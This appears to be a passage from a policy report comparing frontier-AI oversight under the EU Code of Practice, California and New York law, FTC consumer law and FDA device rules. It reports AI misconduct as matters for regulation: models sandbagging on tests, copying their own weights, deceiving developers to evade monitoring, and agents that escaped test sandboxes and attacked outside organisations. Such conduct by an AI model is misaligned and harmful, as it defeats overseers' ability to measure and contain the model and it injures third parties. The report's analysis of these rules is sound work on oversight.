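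Under the Code, an evaluation needs internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the hacking exercises, internal validity means, among other things, using enough exercises and keeping their solutions out of the training data. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. If the exercises use small, tidy networks, the company should record how those differ from real ones. Reproducibility means another team with the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results.

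The company must also seriously try to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, testers have to match the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario and the tools that users are likely to give the model. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each exercise on a single attempt, well below the 50 per cent line. If an attacker tries ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. Real exercises vary in difficulty, and the model might never solve some of them, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, a company that reported only the single-attempt figure could put its model in the wrong tier.

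Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them. The concern is that a model may detect a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques against this but doesn't establish that any of them is good enough.

Under the rules on resources, a test team needs expertise in evaluation and in the risk itself, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can find bugs that would lower the score. For most risks and methods, at least twenty business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests. The team should also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to its internal computations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. If a safeguarded model refuses to help with an attack, testers learn little about what it could do if somebody removed the safeguard,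 so the company also has to test the safeguards under attack.

Alongside these targeted tests, the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This is the closest the chapter comes to a duty to learn about the model rather than to measure it against a threshold.

### The Model Report

The company presents its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must include a detailed justification for why the remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In form, the report resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sorter's technical documentation is more like a file of specifications and signed test results.

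The report also covers how the company trained the model, how it intends the model to behave, what instructions it gives the model before each conversation, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation.

For every relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. If the model behaved strangely in 5 per cent of test runs, five random samples would have only about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). Sixty samples would raise the chance to about 95 per cent. The AI Office may ask for more samples. The company must also include any individual run that materially affects the understanding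 of a risk, but the company decides which runs those are.

The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to fifteen business days later. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company must keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years after release.

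### When the company has to test again

Throughout development and use, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points set in its framework, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a wider release. The full assessment is due before release and again whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds. Such grounds could include further training, access to new tools or a near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company.

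The high-risk rules let a provider avoid a new conformity assessment by describing its retraining in advance, but the Code has no such exemption for planned changes. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Unlike the high-risk rules, the Code can also require a new assessment of an unaltered model, for example if researchers discover a better test or show that an old one doesn't predict real behaviour.

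For its most capable models, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other reason to expect a materially higher risk.

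Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the company knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves work on small, cheap models, but it also lets a company test a new model less because an old one has no known problems.

### Outside evaluators

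Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model before release. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. The company must pass on their available reports and must not control what they publish.

The company can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if an early search found no one qualified. A public call open for twenty business days is one example of an adequate search. After a failed search, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception for failed searches could matter a good deal, because evaluators need expertise in the specific risk, experience in testing models, and secure premises or systems, and few organisations are likely to have all three for biological weapons.

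Under the Code, companies must give outside evaluators "adequate" access, information and time, but each company works out what is adequate in each case. One might give evaluators access to the model's internal computations for a month, while another gives them a chat window for two weeks. Companies must describe this access in their Model Reports, so the AI Office can at least compare what they provided.

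After release, the company must give a further group of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The company must not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, provided they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by at most thirty business days. Researchers who test commercial models without an agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued, so protection from retaliation may matter as much to them as free access.

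### Monitoring, incidents and security

The company must also monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. Methods include user feedback, rewards for finding faults, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. If the company runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The company can see much less of what happens inside the sorter, which belongs to another company.

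The reporting deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must provide an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within sixty days of resolving it.

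The company must state which attackers its security is intended to withstand. These must include outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, as well as insiders. Samwald and colleagues count both employees and AI models as insiders. The listed protections include sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to prevent a model from reaching anything outside them.

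### No presumption and no certificate

A provider that does all this still gets no presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, only compliance with a harmonised standard gives that presumption, and providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard is published. The Code's stated objectives acknowledge that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

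The Code gives the company a recognised way to show that it complies, but the Commission can examine the evidence and reject it. Signing still has some value, because the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

A general-purpose model with systemic risk doesn't need a conformity assessment before release. It gets no CE mark or certificate, and no notified body examines it. The European product scheme checks a product against its intended purpose, which suits a CV sorter better than a model that people will use for many purposes its provider never considered. The AI Office receives the Model Report but doesn't have to approve it, so the provider can release the model on the day it sends the report.

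### What the Commission can do

Under *Article 91*, which RGPD reproduces online, the Commission can start by demanding the documentation that providers must draw up and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, from its online edition of the Act, lets the AI Office test the model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance if the documents aren't enough. The Office must first consult the board of member states, and may appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it can't see which tests officials run.

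When the Commission investigates a systemic risk, it can request access to a model without first exhausting other means, whereas a notified body must exhaust them before it requests access to a biometric system's model. On paper, the most capable models therefore face a weaker check before release than some biometric systems, but a stronger one if the Commission decides to investigate.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request changes, including safeguards where its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, though a recall would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. Oddly, the clause on compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives, but not Article 55. If a provider had tested too little and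 nobody had yet shown that its model was dangerous, the Commission might have to rely on a fine or the broader power to restrict the model.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and, under the implementing regulation, give it at least 21 days to respond. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can lead to a fine even if the model is safe, and that the powers cover providers headquartered outside the EU.

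In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the rules come to a check before release, but it depends on officials discovering the problem in time.

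### The first requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied mostly on talks with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers where these fall short. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. He found the AI Office's earlier approach very cooperative and calls the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading.

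By then two incidents had raised a more specific problem. Both involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks by acting on computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

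Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the AI Office's requests in two October speeches without naming the companies. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models. She may have been referring partly to the August requests, which also went to providers of the most advanced models.

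The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to people interviewed by Bloomberg and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its questions suggest that the voluntary documents did not include enough of this information. A company can decide what to leave out of a voluntary disclosure, but it can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request.

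In November the Commission went back to both companies and asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The first question suggests that four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the regulator still didn't have a count it was satisfied with.

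The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Companies that follow the Code should already have told the Commission where this affects their safeguards, because the Code's drafters gave a less readable chain of thought as an example of what to include in a Model Report.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

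### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The companies' best defence may be that the agents were still in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, and that Article 2(8) also excludes such activities from the Act's scope. According to Constantin, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover incidents during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

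The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would be a strange word to include if nothing before release mattered. But the duty applies only to providers of models that meet the Act's definition, which excludes unreleased research models. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duty as beginning when the provider places the model on the market, but also covering risks created while building it. On this reading, if a model escaped in July and its provider released it in September, the provider would have to account for the July incident, but it would have no duty under Article 55 if it never released the model, however much damage the model had done.

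Much therefore depends on whether the models under test were already on the market, perhaps in another version. The Code treats versions with different tools or fewer safeguards as the same model, so its commitments would cover an unrestricted test copy of a commercial model. The Commission also considers that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, which strengthens its case if the company had built the model into a working system rather than only experimenting with it.

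The Code's commitments cover development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If a signatory broke its testing commitments, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to take action against it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would also have to prove negligence or intent, and an escape from a sandbox doesn't by itself prove that the sandbox was carelessly built.

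The Commission can still question both companies. They have other models on the EU market, so they are providers in any case, and how they contain models under test is relevant to how well they assess the risks of the models they release.

The exemption makes sense for a university group training a small model that never leaves its computers, but less so for agents capable of attacking other organisations, because providers know least about what a new model will do while they are testing it. If the lawyers who defend the broad reading are right, the Act leaves out one of the most dangerous stages of the lifecycle, and legislators would have to amend it to cover that stage.

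### Taking the provider's word

In November several civil society groups, including The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those on computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

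The objection is fair, because the provider counts its own training compute, chooses its tiers, selects its outside evaluators and decides whether the result is acceptable. The incidents also show that the AI Office doesn't consider a provider's voluntary account sufficient.

There are still reasonable arguments for this design. The provider has the model, the computers and most of the people who know how to test it. Methods change so quickly that a test written into law in 2024 would have been useless by 2026. The Code describes finding the most effective methods as an "evolving challenge". Requiring official approval for every release would delay harmless updates as well as dangerous models. The European Commission also expects providers to ensure "a good understanding of their models", and a company that hands all its testing to an authority may learn less about its own product.

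A provider that lies in its self-declaration also takes a greater risk here than in the sorter's case, because officials can demand the raw results, use the model with the same access as an employee, and fine the company for misleading them. Others can also supply evidence. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build on these models, such as the sorter's provider, have been able to complain about their supplier since 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

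These arguments justify letting providers test first, but not leaving the results unchecked. The letter's signatories are mainly asking the EU to use powers it already has. Timing will be a problem even if the AI Office hires enough experts. The Code treats twenty business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but the Model Report isn't due until the day of release. To repeat a provider's tests before the public gets the model, the AI Office would need the report about a month earlier.

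## Frontier model laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under this law, a developer publishes its safety report on its own website and doesn't have to send a copy to any official. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives a safety report on each of the most capable models, although it doesn't have to approve the report. SB 53 relies on researchers, journalists, employees and the state's attorney general to read a company's promises and notice when it breaks them. New York will apply a very similar law from 1 January 2027.

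SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A model with a trillion parameters exceeds this after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenue, including affiliates', was above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that used investors' money to train an equally dangerous model would have to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but wouldn't have to explain how it had assessed the danger.

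The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition includes only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law does not cover discrimination by a system that sorts CVs.

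### The framework and the report

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and models that get around oversight during internal use. The law doesn't prescribe a threshold, a test or a minimum number of outside evaluators.

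The duty to comply makes the company's own promises legally binding, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. The company must review the framework every year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As worded, this seems to let a company relax a safeguard, release a model a week later and explain the change three weeks after that.

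Suppose the company behind the sorter's language model releases a successor to that model in California. By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report with the new model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. The company must also publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial.

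The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### What goes to the state

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only in-house needs none. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. Even so, SB 53 covers models before release more clearly than the EU Act does, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model.

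Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
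- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last item covers a near miss.

Employees may be the only people who can tell whether a published summary matches the test results. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who reports a monthly update. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

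But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. That law helps an engineer who finds a false statement in a transparency report, but it is less helpful to an engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule.

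Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent ceiling would be $1.5 billion. The threat of a public lawsuit probably matters more to such a company than the fine.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. Her memorandum objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate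 (2026) repeats California's thresholds, its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and most of its wording on frameworks and reports. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
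| Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Further reporting duties | Need a new law | The office may add them by regulation |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act |
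| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so registration looks a little like a licence. However, the statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and needn't include anything about how the company tests its models. A developer that fails to file must pay $1,000 a day.

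The power to make regulations could matter more, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can require more reporting and publication, such as information after an incident, without new legislation. It is less clear that the office could prescribe a test or a pass mark. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amended Act, proposed a separate bill in May 2026 that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists that bill as in committee.

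The office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*), and Illinois's own frontier law will take effect in 2027. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

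### The audits California dropped

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had complied, though the auditor might not have rerun any tests.

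In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. None of these objections was specific to audits, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by size.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then expanded SB 53 to build on the group's "trust, but verify" approach, his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Other states moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills after SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability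 less.

There is a reasonable case for starting with publication, which costs little, doesn't delay releases, and gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. An auditor also needs a standard to check against, and no agreed standard for testing frontier models existed in 2024. But this last argument weakened once SB 53 required companies to have frameworks, because an auditor could then check a company against its own framework.

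A reader of a published summary can't tell whether the company tested competently or whether it left out its worst results. This is one form of the audit gap, the difference between the access independent checkers need to verify a safety claim and the access they have. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers' late changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower rules and making assessments of internal use confidential. The last two changes removed some of the ways outsiders might have checked companies' safety claims.

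### The first year in California

Most of what companies published in 2026 resembled what they had published before. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. A system card, the document on tests and risks that developers commonly issue with a new model, can serve as the transparency report. Anthropic, however, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. More significantly, a company can now be sued for making misleading statements about its framework or failing to follow it.

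In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation of a breach, against OpenAI. The company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as high-risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI may be right, but the dispute shows a weakness of the scheme, since a company that drafts its own rules loosely can later choose the reading that suits it.

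The summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test attacked outside organisations, exposed a bigger gap. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener calls this a mistake. The hack fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage only if the model also deceived its own developer.

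A company with nothing to report could still have broken its framework, which must cover risks from internal use, so Attorney General Rob Bonta can investigate more than a missed deadline. He opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News's *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

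The public still knows little about reported incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary of them from January 2027.

### Testing safety claims with consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate AI testing without a specific law on it, because federal law bans unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every trade. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

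Suppose a chatbot company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, but its internal emails show that the experts had two days with an earlier version. No federal statute required the company to allow outside testing, but the FTC could argue that the advertisement deceived subscribers.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. According to Curi's unnamed source, each subpoena ran to more than fifty pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the source's account. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what it did. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs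 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither the subpoenas nor the demand for testimony is a finding that a company broke the law.

Under deception law, a company that made no claims about testing hasn't deceived anyone by failing to test. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish claims. The FTC would still have to show that a technical framework affected what subscribers chose to buy, though few of them have read it. For the attacks on outside organisations, the ban on unfair practices may fit better, since it covers substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid.

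The FTC usually responds to a first violation with an order rather than a fine. Some of its past privacy settlements required companies to hire outside assessors for twenty years, so a settlement over AI safety could require the kind of audit that California dropped.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would move testing away from the developer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

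Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to evaluate models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use such organisations, and it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

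The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic backers, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies use them internally or release them. Of the three bills, it would bring outside testing closest to the stage at which the summer's incidents happened, though a model can escape during testing, before the company uses it internally.

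Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. The White House is moving faster on auditing and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

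## AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market after reviewing the provider's evidence. No official has that power under the frontier model laws of California and New York. Congress laid the basis for the FDA's system in 1976, and the system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, according to Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Unlike a hip implant, which stays the same after surgery, a program that reads X-rays may need retraining whenever hospitals buy new machines.

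The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78 per cent of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an article from August 2026.

### Three routes to market

Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The provider must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

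If a new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, the provider can use the De Novo route. The FDA then decides which controls devices of that type need, and providers of later devices can cite the first one as their predicate. The riskiest devices typically need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 691 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

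After clearance, a provider needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Such a change is roughly the American counterpart of a substantial modification in EU law. Retraining a model to find more disease will often require a new 510(k), so a provider that retrained twice a year could spend much of its time waiting for clearance.

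### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022 Congress gave providers a way to avoid these repeated submissions. A provider can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the provider can later make the changes it describes without seeking authorisation again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, so a provider may propose a different approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the provider has to follow it.

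One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube in the lung instead of the stomach can kill a patient, so the program moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The provider wants to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

The provider begins by describing each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. It also has to state how often it expects to release updates, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the provider propose a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The FDA would therefore be unlikely to accept a vague entry that might pass under internal control in the EU.

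For each change, the protocol then covers four subjects:

- **Data:** where new images will come from, who will decide the right answer for each one, and how the provider will keep test images away from the people training the model
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts retraining, such as a certain number of new images or a shift in the kind of images coming in
- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are the results the new version must achieve before release
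- **Updates:** how hospitals will receive the new version and learn what has changed, and how the provider will monitor it afterwards

Test images should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training images. Otherwise the model might do well only because it has learned the imaging practices of one radiology department.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests would control those risks. The assessment also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Retraining for higher sensitivity and adding a new machine might each be safe alone, but the more sensitive model might produce many false alarms on the new machine's grainier images.

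### What the provider may change

A plan can cover better performance on the same task, new sources of the same kind of input, and some changes in use, such as improving the device for a group of patients who already fall within its approved use. It can't change the device's intended use. The FDA gives hypothetical cases on both sides of the line:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
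|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube checker | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes; adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Skin lesion analyser | Running on phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Using a thermal camera; a version for patients |
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a fixed margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it begins |
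| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator case shows how strict the scheme is. The plan covered the change, but the provider lost the exemption because it couldn't use the method it had promised for establishing the right answers. The collapsed lung feature needs a new submission even though it used the same image database and performed as well as the feeding tube model.

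If a provider departs from its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can then seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop sales.

### Retraining the feeding tube checker

The FDA leaves the numbers in its examples blank, so suppose the original checker has a sensitivity of 92 per cent, meaning that it flags 92 per cent of misplaced tubes. The provider wants to add three new X-ray machines, A, B and C. Under its plan, it may release the retrained model only if it can be 95 per cent confident that sensitivity on images from the new machines is at least 85 per cent.

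The provider collects 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes from the new machines, and the retrained model flags 356 of them, or 89 per cent. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 400), or about 0.0156. The lower confidence bound is therefore 0.89 − 1.645 × 0.0156, or about 86.4 per cent, and the model passes. With only 100 images and the same detection rate, the bound would have been about 83.9 per cent and the model would have failed. Basing the criterion on the lower bound gives the provider a reason to collect enough data.

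The results for each machine are less reassuring:

| Machine | Misplaced tubes | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 150 | 94% |
| B | 150 | 140 | 93% |
| C | 90 | 66 | 73% |
| All | 400 | 356 | 89% |

The model misses more than a quarter of misplaced tubes on machine C, but the overall result doesn't show this because the model does well on A and B. An FDA reviewer who reads the plan beforehand can insist that the floor apply to each machine separately. If the plan also treats each machine as a separate change, the provider can add A and B now and C once a later version passes.

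The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent but be useless for sorting a queue.

Retraining could also make the model worse on older machines. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity on those machines to fall by up to three percentage points, and three yearly updates take it from 92 per cent to 90, 88 and 86. Ignoring sampling error, each version is within three points of the one before, so a provider that compared only consecutive versions could let sensitivity fall a little every year without failing a test. The FDA recommends comparing a new version with the original device as well as the latest version. The second update would fail the comparison with the original, since 88 is four points below 92.

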